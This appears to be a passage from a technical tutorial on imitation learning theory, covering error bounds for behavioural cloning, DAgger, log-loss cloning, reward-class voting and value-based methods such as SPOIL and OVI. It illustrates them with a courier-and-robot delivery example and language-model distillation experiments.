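A learned cost, which is also a substitute for the true cost, assigns a number to any behaviour in any state, and a policy can have a lower learned cost than the expert. A surrogate loss instead measures disagreement with the expert, so computing it in a state requires knowing the expert's action there, and no policy can have a lower loss than a perfect copy. A high surrogate loss doesn't imply a large gap, although a low one can guarantee a small gap. In the delivery example, policy C is faster and safer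 than the courier, but its surrogate loss is high if it achieves this by taking other streets.

### The horizon-squared bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner picks a different action with probability p, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + H²p.

This follows from the total variation bound with R = H. Let the robot and the courier start in the same state and meet the same random events for as long as they choose the same actions. Their runs can differ only if the robot makes a mistake while still on the courier's path. The chance of a mistake there averages p per step, so the chance of at least one, and therefore the total variation distance, is at most Hp. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* extends the bound to experts who randomise by letting p be the average total variation distance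 between the two policies' action probabilities.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the robot can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. For example, a courier's route might cost nothing, while any wrong turn leads to a district that costs 1 per step and has no way out. A robot that errs on one step in 1,000 then has an expected cost of about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the cost.

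### DAgger trains on the learner's own states

A cloned robot gets lost because nobody has told it what the courier would do off her route. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, supplies that information. It trains a first policy on the expert's own runs, then repeats the cycle described earlier, in which the expert labels the states that the current policy reaches and the learner retrains. It then returns the policy that best predicts the expert on validation data.

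The guarantee involves a second quantity, u. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability p on the states that it visits itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uHp.

The proof uses a policy that follows the robot for the first t steps and the courier for the rest. Raising t by one gives the robot control of one more action, and after H increases it controls the whole run. The robot's action differs from the courier's with a probability that averages p over the run, and each difference adds at most u to the cost.

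If the courier could always recover from a wrong turn at an extra cost of 3, then 100 steps with p = 0.001 would add at most 0.3. In the town with the inescapable district, u is as large as H and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. The learner can't compute u because it depends on the unknown true cost. But no step costs more than 1, so someone who knows the town could bound u by working out how quickly the courier could get back on schedule.

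The other unknown is how small p can become. DAgger is a no-regret algorithm, like the cost player's gradient steps. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, the best policy in the sequence is within uHp* of the expert, plus a constant, where p* is the lowest error that any policy in the class achieves on all the collected states. If no policy in the class can copy the courier in those states, p* stays high no matter how long training lasts. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

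### How much data a table of states requires

The bounds so far take the error rate as given. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* relates it to the number of demonstrations for problems with a finite number |S| of states, where the learner may choose a separate action for each state at each step.

If the expert is deterministic, a cloned policy copies her at every state and step that the N recorded runs visited, and errs only elsewhere. Suppose she is in a certain state at a certain step with probability x. All N recordings miss it with probability (1 − x)^N, so it adds at most x(1 − x)^N to the expected error at that step, which is never more than 1/(eN), or about 0.37/N. Summing over the states gives p ≤ 0.37|S|/N, and the horizon-squared bound then limits the expected gap to 0.37|S|H²/N. For a town with 50 states, 20 steps and 10,000 recorded runs, this limit is 0.74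 out of a possible 20.

The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the learner runs N times in the environment and can query the expert at every state it visits. The learner can only ask about states it reaches, and in the environments used for the proof, a wrong guess at a new state spoils the rest of the run. DAgger's advantage depends on u being small, which it isn't in these environments.

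A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better. The paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings in half and copies the expert's action at every state in the first half. At the remaining states, it chooses actions so that, among runs that leave the covered states, the learner's visits match the frequencies in the second half. Its expected gap is at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/N, which is a tenth of cloning's bound for 100 steps. However, the matching step requires minimising an expression built from polynomials of degree H, which no efficient method can do in general.

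### Log loss and the second factor of H

For more than a decade after Ross and Bagnell's result, the factor H² looked like the price of learning offline. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a learner whose class contains the expert often doesn't have to pay it. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which is the usual training loss for language models. The log loss of a policy on a recorded run is −ln g(τ), where

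g(τ) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_H | s_H)

is the probability that the policy would take all the recorded actions in the recorded states.

The proof is short when the expert is deterministic and the class contains M policies, one of them the expert's:

1. The average of g over the expert's runs is 1 − q, where q is the total variation distance between the policy's trajectories and the expert's. The transition probabilities are the same for both, so they cancel.

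2. The expert's policy has g = 1 on every recorded run. Its log loss is zero, the lowest possible, so cloning must return some policy with g = 1 on all N runs.

3. Since g never exceeds 1 and averages 1 − q, it equals 1 on a new run with probability at most 1 − q. A policy at distance q therefore passes all N tests with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^{−qN}.

4. By the union bound, the chance that any policy at distance q or more passes is at most M e^{−qN}. Setting this equal to δ gives q = ln(M/δ)/N.

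Combining this with the total variation bound, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ R ln(M/δ) / N.

Foster and colleagues measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation. This choice lets them also handle infinite classes and experts that randomise.

The bound now depends on the horizon H only through R and M. Like Q_max earlier, R stays at 1 when only the final answer counts. If every step can cost 1, R equals H, and the bound grows linearly with H as long as M doesn't depend on H.

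One recorded run tests a policy H times, which the older analysis did not account for. A policy that errs on one step in 1,000, spread evenly over the run, makes a mistake on about 10% of 100-step runs, so 50 recordings have a more than 99% chance of revealing an error, compared with 5% for 50 separate state-action pairs. If all candidate policies are deterministic, minimizing the log loss selects the same policies as minimizing the number of mistakes, so the improvement in this case comes entirely from the analysis.

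This is consistent with the lower bound of order |S|H²/N, because that bound is for learners whose policies can use a different rule at each step. With four actions, there are 4^{|S|H} such policies, so ln M is proportional to H and supplies the second factor of H. If a policy must use the same rule at every step, there are only 4^{|S|} possible policies. With 50 states, 20 steps, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound containing ln M is 2.8 when the rule can change between steps and 0.14 when it can't.

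Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, querying the expert can't improve on this in the worst case, even where mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose that on one day in N the robot spends all H steps in the old town, where the courier always keeps left or always keeps right. Each step on the wrong side costs 1, and the robot can switch sides at the next step, so u is 1. The probability that N recorded days all miss the old town is about 0.37. The robot then has to guess a side, which costs it H/2 on average on an old-town day, so its expected gap is about 0.18H/N. If the robot ran N days itself and queried the courier, it would reach the old town no more often, and a map wouldn't show which side she prefers.

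If the expert randomises, the guarantee is weaker. At the earlier fork, she tosses a fair coin. If left costs 0 and right costs 1, then after 100 recorded tosses the robot's estimate of how often she goes right is typically off by 0.05, and its expected cost is off by the same amount. These errors average to zero over training runs, which is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* can prove an average gap that shrinks like 1/N, up to a logarithm, even for randomising experts. A bound that holds with high probability must also cover the unlucky runs, and the one Foster and colleagues prove shrinks only like 1/√N when the expert randomises between actions with different expected costs.

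### Older rankings of cloning and cost learning

Many comparisons list cloning with a factor of H² and methods that match the expert's visits with a smaller power of H. Their conclusion that matching methods are better for long tasks is only partly right. In the worst case, MIMIC-MD does need less data than any offline learner, because a lower bound shows that no offline learner can improve on H². But both results are for separate policies at each step. When one rule covers all steps and the policy class contains it, cloning's dependence on the horizon is also linear.

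Cloning can also need far fewer demonstrations. With ten features and an effective horizon of 10, ILARL's theorem required about 170,000 recorded runs to keep the expert-data error to 0.5. For a ten-step task with costs between −1 and 1, a deterministic expert and a class of a million policies, the bound above requires about 670 runs and no interaction for the same gap and confidence. The two figures depend on different assumptions, which a ranking by powers of H doesn't show. ILARL needs linear costs and transitions but lets the expert follow any policy, while cloning's figure holds only if the courier's policy is among the million.

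### Language models that can and can't copy their teacher

A learner may be unable to copy the expert, as when a robot is too wide for the courier's alley or a small language model can't follow a large one's reasoning. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters as students. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and DeepScaleR, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given integers to reach a target, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24.

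They trained a copy of the student's starting model by reinforcement learning to obtain an expert that the student could certainly represent. They then trained the original model on the expert's answers by supervised fine-tuning, which is cloning with the log loss. The student matched the expert on all three tasks. They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the expert assigns to them. This improved neither accuracy nor the speed of learning, which is consistent with the theory of Foster and colleagues.

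Fine-tuning on other experts' answers worked much less well. The student learned from ready-made solutions on Countdown, and on GSM8K from the answers of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. In both cases, the student fell well short of the expert. Training on such answers also made it perform worse on unfamiliar Countdown problems and forget more of its earlier skills.

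This experiment can't show that representability caused the whole shortfall, because answers from another source also differ in style and length from those the student would write. It also didn't include on-policy distillation from the same unrepresentable experts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies for the claim that distillation does better in that setting.

### Failure in a single step

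Their theory isolates the problem more cleanly by treating a whole answer as one action, so the horizon is 1 and errors can't compound. Suppose that each prompt has three possible answers. The first is right, but the student can't produce it. The student can produce the other two, one of which is right and the other wrong. The expert gives the first answer 99% of the time and the other right answer 1% of the time. The expert is therefore perfect, and so is some policy in the student's class.

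With ten equally likely prompts and 1,000 demonstrations, the recordings omit the useful answer to any given prompt with probability 0.999^{1000}, or about 0.37. The student then has to guess, so overall it gets about 18% of prompts wrong. If its class had contained the expert, the bound for cloning would have been about 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert gives the useful answer once in m demonstrations, the worst-case error of any offline learner is at least of order m ln M / N, until that bound reaches a constant. Here m can be arbitrarily large, even though both the expert and the best student are perfect.

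An online learner can solve this example with one query per prompt. It proposes one of its two answers and asks what probability the expert assigns to it, which is 1% if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it instead asked the expert for another answer, as in DAgger, it would usually get the one it can't use. The advantage here comes from richer feedback, not from visiting new states.

The total variation bound is very loose in this example. The perfect student is at a distance of 0.99 from the expert, so the bound allows a gap of 0.99, but the true gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch in practice. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its outputs, using 840 answers to competition mathematics problems from each model. The difference in answer lengths alone implies a total variation distance of at least 0.30,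 but the models' accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

When a student can't copy the expert exactly, the true cost determines which departures are harmless. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with answers that are points in a plane. An answer is correct if its vertical coordinate is at least 0, and the expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2). One student can move the centre of its answers only along the vertical axis. On-policy distillation moves the centre to (0, 2), and 97.7% of the student's answers are correct. Another student can move its centre only along the diagonal where both coordinates are equal. It ends up at (0, 0), the closest it can get to the expert, and half of its answers are correct. It would have done much better further up the diagonal.

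The theorem for online learning splits the expert's signal into a multiple of the true reward plus a remainder. It rules out the second case by assuming that the remainder can't make a poor student policy look good. So online feedback doesn't restore the guarantee for every bounded cost. The assumption also depends on the true reward, so a learner that never sees the reward can't check it.

### Learning a cost when the policy can't copy the expert

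In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) return to learned costs for the case where the policy class may exclude the expert. They assume that a known class of rewards contains the true one. The learner can act in the environment, so it can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes have a high cost.

A learner with unlimited computing time would need only a modest amount of expert data. The algorithm STILE compares every pair of policies and picks one whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. That policy's performance gap to the expert is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance that any policy in the class achieves, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. But STILE requires the transition probabilities, and a class of neural networks has far too many pairs to compare. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem showing that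 no algorithm is fast in every case. In some environments with H steps, a learner needs on the order of 2^H queries, about a billion for 30 steps, even if it has the rewards and the expert provides the exact value of every action.

They therefore add a condition on how flexible the policy class is. Written with costs, let A(s, a) = V^π(s; c) − Q^π(s, a; c) be the amount saved by taking action a once and then continuing with the current policy π. The completeness error is

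κ = max_{π,c} { E_s[ max_a A(s, a) ] − max_{π′} E_s[ A(s, π′(s)) ] },

where s is drawn from the states the expert visits, π and π′ range over the learner's policies, and c ranges over the cost class. The first term is the saving from the best action in every state, and the second is the best saving that a single policy in the class can achieve. Suppose that at a tenth of the courier's states the best action is to climb stairs, which the robot can't do, and its best alternative costs 0.5 more. Those states then contribute 0.05 to the error. Copying her exact actions isn't required, so κ can be small even when the surrogate loss is high.

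The algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between a no-regret update of the learned cost and an improvement of the policy. To improve the policy, it works backwards from the last step and starts the robot in states taken from the demonstrations. This saves the robot from having to find those states by exploration. With unlimited expert data, the average policy after K rounds has a gap of at most about

Hκ + H²b + H√(ln|C| / K),

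where b is the error of the policy-improvement step and |C| is the number of costs in the class. More rounds shrink the last term and more computation shrinks the second, but neither affects Hκ. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that this term is linear in the horizon, unlike the H²p of cloning. However, a gap can't exceed H when each step costs at most 1, so the bound is informative only if κ is below 1 and b is below 1/H. They also acknowledge that κ doesn't capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, for example at the edge of a cliff.

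Starting from the expert's states can waste effort if the learner could never reach them. A robot gains nothing by practising the top of a staircase it can't climb. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding other data to the starting states helps when these data cover the states the learner's best available policy would visit. The benefit depends on how good that coverage is and on the amount of each kind of data.

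They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version a barrier blocked the expert's route, and in another a time limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze. The robot learned faster when it started from states it could reach than when it started from the expert's states. In the more restrictive version, starting from reachable states was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In a second set of tests, the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's, and suitable starting states again sped up learning, while cloning did poorly in both sets.

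In these tests, the extra starting states came from the best policy the learner could execute, which is more help than an engineer would normally have. Starting a run from a chosen state also requires a simulator or someone to put the robot in that state.

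## When a class containing the true reward is not enough

GUITAR and the algorithms for linear MDPs assume a known class of costs that contains the true one. GUITAR also needs a flexible policy class, and the linear-MDP algorithms need transitions that are linear in known features. Without extra assumptions like these, knowing such a class is enough for tasks with a single decision but not for tasks with two, even if the class contains only the true cost. The papers that prove these results use rewards instead of costs, so higher totals are better in what follows.

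### One decision with many right answers

Suppose the robot has arrived at an address and only has to decide where to leave the parcel. The reward is 1 if the place suits the customer and 0 otherwise. The courier's log shows one acceptable place per delivery, not all of them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies problems of this kind, with questions instead of addresses and answers instead of parcel spots. Its main example is supervised fine-tuning of language models. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and the model has to produce only one.

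The paper compares two assumptions. The demonstrator-class assumption is that a known class of policies contains the expert's policy, which is the policy realisability that cloning requires. The reward-class assumption is that a known class R contains the true reward, while the expert may follow any policy. For mathematics problems, the first means modelling how particular students write their solutions, and the second means modelling what makes a solution correct.

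If the expert always answers correctly, the reward-class assumption is weaker than the policy-class assumption. Given a class of M policies, one can build a reward from each policy by assigning 1 to every answer the policy might give and 0 to all others, which yields at most M rewards. A learner that scores well under the reward built from the expert's policy gives answers the expert might have given, which are all correct.

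The reverse conversion fails because one reward can have many optimal policies. If two places at each of 1,000 addresses earn full reward, 2^1000 deterministic policies are optimal, along with infinitely many randomised ones. In the extreme case, every answer to every question is correct and the learner knows it. The learner then needs no data to match the expert's reward, but if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data lets it reproduce the expert's choices on all of them.

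Building rewards from policies requires an optimal expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano and colleagues give an example in which the expert takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time. The reward built from the policies gives both actions the same score, so a learner that relies on it takes each action half the time and earns 0.4 less per step than the expert.

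### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Cloning with the log loss picks from a policy class the policy that makes the recorded answers most likely, so someone who has only a reward class must first turn it into a policy class. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural ways to do this can each fail, even when the reward class contains only two rewards and the expert is always right.

One option is a policy class containing every policy that is optimal for some reward in R. Suppose one candidate reward accepts only the porch and another accepts the porch or the shed. The porch-only reward is the true one, so every record shows a porch delivery, which fits both candidates. A policy that uses the porch at recorded addresses and the shed everywhere else is in the class because it is optimal for the second reward, and it achieves the maximum likelihood because it matches every record. If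 nearly all future deliveries go to new addresses, this policy is nearly always wrong.

The other option is to include one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the places that the reward accepts. Suppose an address has 20 possible places, and the true reward accepts 11 of them. A rival reward accepts the other nine and one of the 11, ten in total. The courier always uses the one place that both accept. The rival's policy chooses it with probability 1/10 and the true reward's policy with probability 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the rival. The robot is then right on one delivery in ten, however many records it has. With more places, its success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

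### A vote among rewards

Joshi and colleagues replace likelihood with a vote. Every reward in R starts with a weight of 1. For each recorded delivery, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose the place with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.

2. Look up where the courier left the parcel.

3. Set the weight of every reward that rejects the courier's place to zero.

4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the courier's place but rejects the algorithm's.

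Step 4 is the unusual one, because the algorithm never finds out whether its own choice was acceptable. It raises these weights in case it was not. With four candidate rewards, one delivery changes the weights like this:

| Places the reward accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Porch (true reward) | 1 | 2 |
| Porch, shed | 1 | 1 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 |
| Shed, neighbour | 1 | 0 |

Before the delivery, the shed has three votes and the porch two, so the algorithm chooses the shed. This is a mistake, because the courier chooses the porch. Afterwards the porch has a total weight of 3 and the shed 1, so the algorithm chooses correctly from then on.

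The algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. Step 4 adds weight only to rewards that accept the courier's place but not the algorithm's. Step 3 removes the weight of every reward that accepts the algorithm's place but not the courier's. Because the algorithm chose the place with the most support, it removes at least as much weight as it adds, so the total never exceeds its starting value of |R|. The courier is always right, so the true reward never loses its weight, which doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, so 2^M ≤ |R|.

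For a million rewards, this allows at most 19 mistakes. A plain majority vote, which eliminates inconsistent rewards but never doubles the weights of the others, can make about half a million mistakes in the worst case. If the algorithm may suggest k places and counts as right if any is acceptable, a modified version makes at most log_{k+1}|R| mistakes, or nine for a million rewards and three suggestions.

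To turn this into a policy, Joshi and colleagues run once through the m recorded answers and then, for each new question, use the weights from a randomly chosen point in that run. If the expert's answers are all optimal, the gap is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rewards, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that takes about 4,000 demonstrations. The number of possible answers doesn't matter. A version with gentler weight changes handles experts who make mistakes. If the expert falls short of the best possible average reward by at most Δ, the gap shrinks like √(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m. As Joshi and colleagues point out, one can adapt an algorithm that Syed and Schapire published in 2007 to get the slower 1/√m rate in this setting.

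So in one-step problems a reward class is enough as far as data are concerned, but the algorithm can be impractical to run. It stores a weight for every reward, and a neural network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^{32N} rewards.

### Two decisions and a thousand gates

In the parcel problem, the reward depends directly on the robot's choice. In a variant, the robot first chooses one of two gates at each address. One gate leads to the porch and the other to a locked yard, and which is which varies by address. A parcel earns 1 on the porch and 0 in the yard. The robot knows these rewards, so its reward class contains only the true reward, but it doesn't know where each gate leads.

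Viano and colleagues prove that a learner may need on the order of X/ε rounds in a problem of this form, even if it can try the gates and query the expert. Here the number of states is proportional to X. The proof uses one ordinary address, whose gates the robot knows, and X rare addresses, each of which comes up with probability q = 4ε/X.

1. A round reveals something only about the address where it starts. If the robot tries a gate, it sees where that gate leads. If it asks the courier, it learns which gate she would use. Either way, the other addresses remain unknown.

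2. After n rounds, a given rare address has never come up with probability (1 − q)^n. If a coin toss decided which of its gates leads to the porch, the robot chooses the wrong one half the time there.

3. The expected gap, averaged over all such towns, is therefore at least X · q · ½ · (1 − q)^n = 2ε(1 − q)^n.

4. If n is below X/(8ε), then qn is below ½, and (1 − q)^n is at least 1 − qn, which is above ½. The average gap then exceeds ε, so it exceeds ε in at least one town.

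With 1,000 rare addresses and ε = 0.01, the robot needs at least 12,500 rounds, even though together they make up only 4% of its deliveries. The reward class has only one member, so a bound based on its size would contain log 1 = 0.

The old-town example in the previous section also relied on places missing from the data, but there the robot didn't know the true cost. Here it does, so the worst-case gap over its class is exactly the true gap, and a policy with a small worst-case gap is still as good as promised. Finding such a policy takes so many rounds because the robot knows which places are good but not which actions lead to them.

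### Why the positive results survive

The voting algorithm of Joshi and colleagues also works for tasks with several steps and deterministic transitions if each member of the class specifies both the transitions and the reward. The gate problem has 2^X possible maps, so when the class has to include the map, the logarithm of the class size is proportional to X. The number of demonstrations is then again of order X/ε, so the two results agree.

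Linear MDPs avoid the problem only when a small number of features describes the transitions. In the gate problem, each of the 2(X + 1) gates leads to a different place, so the table of transition probabilities from gates to places has rank 2(X + 1). A linear MDP writes this table as the product of a feature table and a second table. The rank of that product can't exceed the number of features, so at least 2(X + 1) features are needed. The bounds for ILARL and BRIG grow with the cube of the number of features, so they are no better than X/ε here.

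Now suppose that the right gates are all the same colour, either green or red, and that the robot only has to tell a delivered parcel from an undelivered one. Two features, one for green gates and one for red, describe the first move completely. A single trial at any address shows the robot what green gates do, even at addresses it has never visited, because the assumption about features already includes the fact that gates of the same colour behave alike.

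### Three ways to write the gap

Value realisability is the assumption that the class contains the expert's value function instead of the reward. The value function depends on the transitions as well as the reward, because a gate's value to the courier is 1 if it leads to the porch and 0 if it leads to the yard. This assumption doesn't make the gate problem easy, since a class that covers every possible town has to contain 2^X value functions. It helps when the value function is simple but the expert's behaviour is not.

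Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu laid the groundwork in 2021 with a framework called moment matching. A moment here is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, and the learner tries to match the expert's moments for every function in a class. If the functions are rewards, this is the comparison of occupancy measures from earlier sections. The gap can also be written with value functions, in two ways. Let Q_h^E be the expert's action-value function at step h and Q_h^π the learner's, and let Q(s, π) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. Then

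J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E_{s∼π} [ Q_h^E(s, π_E) − Q_h^E(s, π) ]

and also

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E_{s∼π_E} [ Q_h^π(s, π_E) − Q_h^π(s, π) ].

The upper formula follows from the hybrid policies in DAgger's proof, because each extra step that the robot controls changes the total reward by a difference in the courier's values. The lower formula follows from hybrid policies in which the courier controls the first steps and the robot controls the rest.

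The upper formula averages over the learner's states, so estimating it requires asking the expert what she would do in them, but its only unknown value function is the expert's. The lower formula averages over the expert's states, which the recordings already contain. However, it uses the learner's values, which change with every policy the learner tries, so a class must contain a great many functions to include them all.

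Viano and colleagues therefore consider "On-Q", the framework's version for expert values, the closest predecessor of their own algorithm. In On-Q, if the learner matches the expert's moments to within ε at each step, its total gap is at most of order μHε, where μ measures how recoverable mistakes are, much like u in DAgger's bound. They also note that the lower bound with the gates rules out a general guarantee for the reward-matching version.

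### SPOIL, which works offline but needs every policy's values

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, use the lower formula in a discounted problem. Their algorithm is called SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning). It starts from recorded state-action pairs and repeats two updates:

- The critic chooses the function Q in its class for which the expert's recorded actions exceed the current policy's actions by the largest average amount.

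- The actor multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales.

After K rounds, SPOIL outputs one of its policies at random. The critic has the same role as the cost player in earlier algorithms, but it compares actions at states the expert visited, so the learner never has to act in the environment.

The proof assumes that the class contains the value function of every policy SPOIL might produce. If all value functions are linear in d known features, about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) expert samples are enough. With d = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that is 400,000 before constants and logarithms. For general classes, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. The expert may follow any policy, even an erratic human one that no policy class would contain. In tests on standard benchmarks, a neural-network version of SPOIL did better than behavioural cloning and was competitive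 with the best offline methods.

Enlarging the class doesn't necessarily make this assumption true. With more functions available to the critic, the actor can reach new policies, and the class must contain the values of those policies too. The assumption therefore restricts the environment itself. Viano and colleagues contrast it with value realisability for the expert alone, which one can satisfy by adding a single function to the class, provided one knows which function to add.

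### OVI, one step at a time

Their own algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), uses the upper formula. For each step h, from the start of the task to the end, it does the following:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to h − 1, record the state reached, and ask the expert for an action there. Repeat this n times.

2. Begin with a policy for step h that chooses all actions with equal probability.

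3. Find the function Q in the class for which the expert's answers exceed the current policy's actions by the largest average amount over the n states.

4. Multiply each action's probability by exp(ηQ) and rescale. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K policies.

5. Average the K policies, and use the result at step h from then on.

The guarantee follows from a chain of comparisons. The class contains the expert's value function, so step 3 always finds a function that exposes at least as large a shortfall on the n states as the expert's values would. The updates in step 4 keep the average of these shortfalls below about 2Q_max √(ln A / K), where A is the number of actions and Q_max the largest possible total reward. The true gap is then small too, up to the error from using n sampled states. With suitable n and K, OVI has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after about

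H⁵ Q_max⁴ ln A ln(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

queries to the expert, up to logarithmic factors, where 𝒬 is the class of value functions. No policy class appears in this bound.

The fourth power of ε arises because the sampling error must be small simultaneously for every policy that OVI might produce. Each policy depends on up to K functions from the class, so there are up to about |𝒬|^K policies, whose logarithm is K ln|𝒬|. K itself grows like 1/ε², and estimating an average to within ε requires another factor of 1/ε². If the class is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any of its members, a single function can replace all K, and the bound improves to 1/ε². A variant called OVI+ needs only 1/ε² expert queries for any finite class because it reuses the expert's answers, although it still needs about 1/ε⁴ runs of its own.

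For a ten-step task with four actions, a total reward of at most 1, a million candidate value functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ queries, ignoring constant factors. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class of a million policies, the cloning bound from the previous section requires about 170 recorded runs. OVI's theorem is useful only when no policy class of reasonable size contains the expert.

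### A courier with complicated habits

Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which that happens. In the delivery town, an example could be a courier who passes a lamp-post on the left or the right, depending on which of 20 windows across the street are lit. Both sides are equally safe, but stepping into the road is bad. There are 2²⁰ patterns of lit windows, and the courier might have any habit that sends her left for half of them and right for the rest. A policy class that contains every such habit has at least 2^{1,048,555} members. The logarithm of the class size in the cloning bound is then about 727,000, so for a task with a total reward of at most 1, the bound rules out no gap until there are more than 727,000 recorded runs.

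All these couriers have the same value function. Left and right have equal values, the road has a lower one, and the windows are irrelevant. In the paper's version, this function belongs to a class described by two numbers. The courier need not be optimal either. In the construction, she earns half of what she could because she chooses poorly at a later step.

A robot that always passed on the left would do at least as well as any of these couriers, so the task itself is easy. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that the example concerns the difficulty of representing the expert's policy exactly, not the difficulty of control.

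### Why recordings are not enough

Could an offline algorithm succeed with only the expert's value function in its class? Suppose the robot can leave its depot by the main street, which leads straight to the customer, or by a canal path, which leads to a fork where only one turn reaches the customer. The courier knows the right turn, so both routes are worth 1 to her, but she always takes the street.

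The class contains two value functions, one in which left is the correct turn at the fork and one in which right is. The recordings never show the fork, so they are the same in either case. Any policy computed from the values alone must treat the street and the canal path equally, so it takes the canal path half the time. Averaged over the two cases, it turns the wrong way at the fork half the time. The average gap is therefore 1/4, and more recordings don't reduce it. The theorem by Viano and colleagues covers SPOIL and every other offline algorithm whose policy is a function of weighted sums of value functions from the class. When they ran SPOIL 500 times on this problem, choosing between the two cases at random, its average gap stayed constant, while OVI's fell to zero.

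Cloning would solve this problem easily by copying the courier's choice of street. The problem becomes hard for cloning too if there are X rare starting points, each with one direct street and one that leads to the fork. The courier always takes the direct street. Both streets are still worth 1 to her everywhere, so the class still needs only two value functions. At a starting point missing from the recordings, an offline learner takes the wrong street half the time and then the wrong turn half the time. By the same calculation as for the gates, it needs on the order of X/ε recordings. Viano and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for all offline learners, with two-step tasks and two value functions.

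An interactive learner needs only one query, at the fork. That query identifies the correct value function, and either street is acceptable from any starting point.

Offline learning is possible again if the courier's own runs visit every state that the robot might reach. Viano and colleagues prove a guarantee for SPOIL under this condition. It assumes that the expert is optimal, and the only function that the class must contain is her value function. They don't consider this coverage of states easy to achieve in practice.

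### Choosing an answer one token at a time

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Because the transitions are known, the gate problem can't arise, and one can treat the whole answer as a single action, as Joshi and colleagues do. But their algorithm then has to find the best complete answer under its current weights, out of about 10^470 candidates if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and answers are 100 tokens long.

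OVI would instead make 100 choices among 50,000 tokens. Its class must then contain the expert's probability of reaching a correct answer from every partial answer, which is a stronger requirement than containing a reward for complete answers. Developers already train similar models, called process reward models, to score the steps of a solution. OVI also needs to query a stronger model during training, as on-policy distillation does. Viano and colleagues offer this as a theoretical reason why process reward models and on-policy distillation help, and leave experiments with language models to future work.

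### Small networks that imitate a larger one

They tested OVI on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert in each task was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Behavioural cloning and SPOIL received ten expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received the expert's labels on ten of the learner's own trajectories. Each configuration ran with 50 random seeds.

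When the learner was as large as the expert, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the best results overall and still performed well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL usually deteriorated faster than OVI, most clearly on the pole and the two-link arm. One would expect this pattern if a small network can represent the expert's values more easily than its policy, or than the values of all the policies SPOIL goes through.

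The reason for OVI's advantage varied by task. On the pole and the two-link arm, both value-based methods beat both policy-based ones, so learning values seems to have mattered most. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, OVI and DAgger were ahead, which suggests that the queries mattered most.

The experiments don't test the theorem directly. Width is only a stand-in for what a network can represent, and nobody checked whether the small networks could represent the expert's value function. The tested version of OVI also differs from the one in the proof, because it trains a single policy for all steps, approximates the updates with a deep reinforcement-learning method, and mixes the expert's states with its own. The experimenters tuned every method with equal-sized networks and kept those settings for the smaller ones, so some of the decline may come from settings that didn't suit the smaller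 networks.

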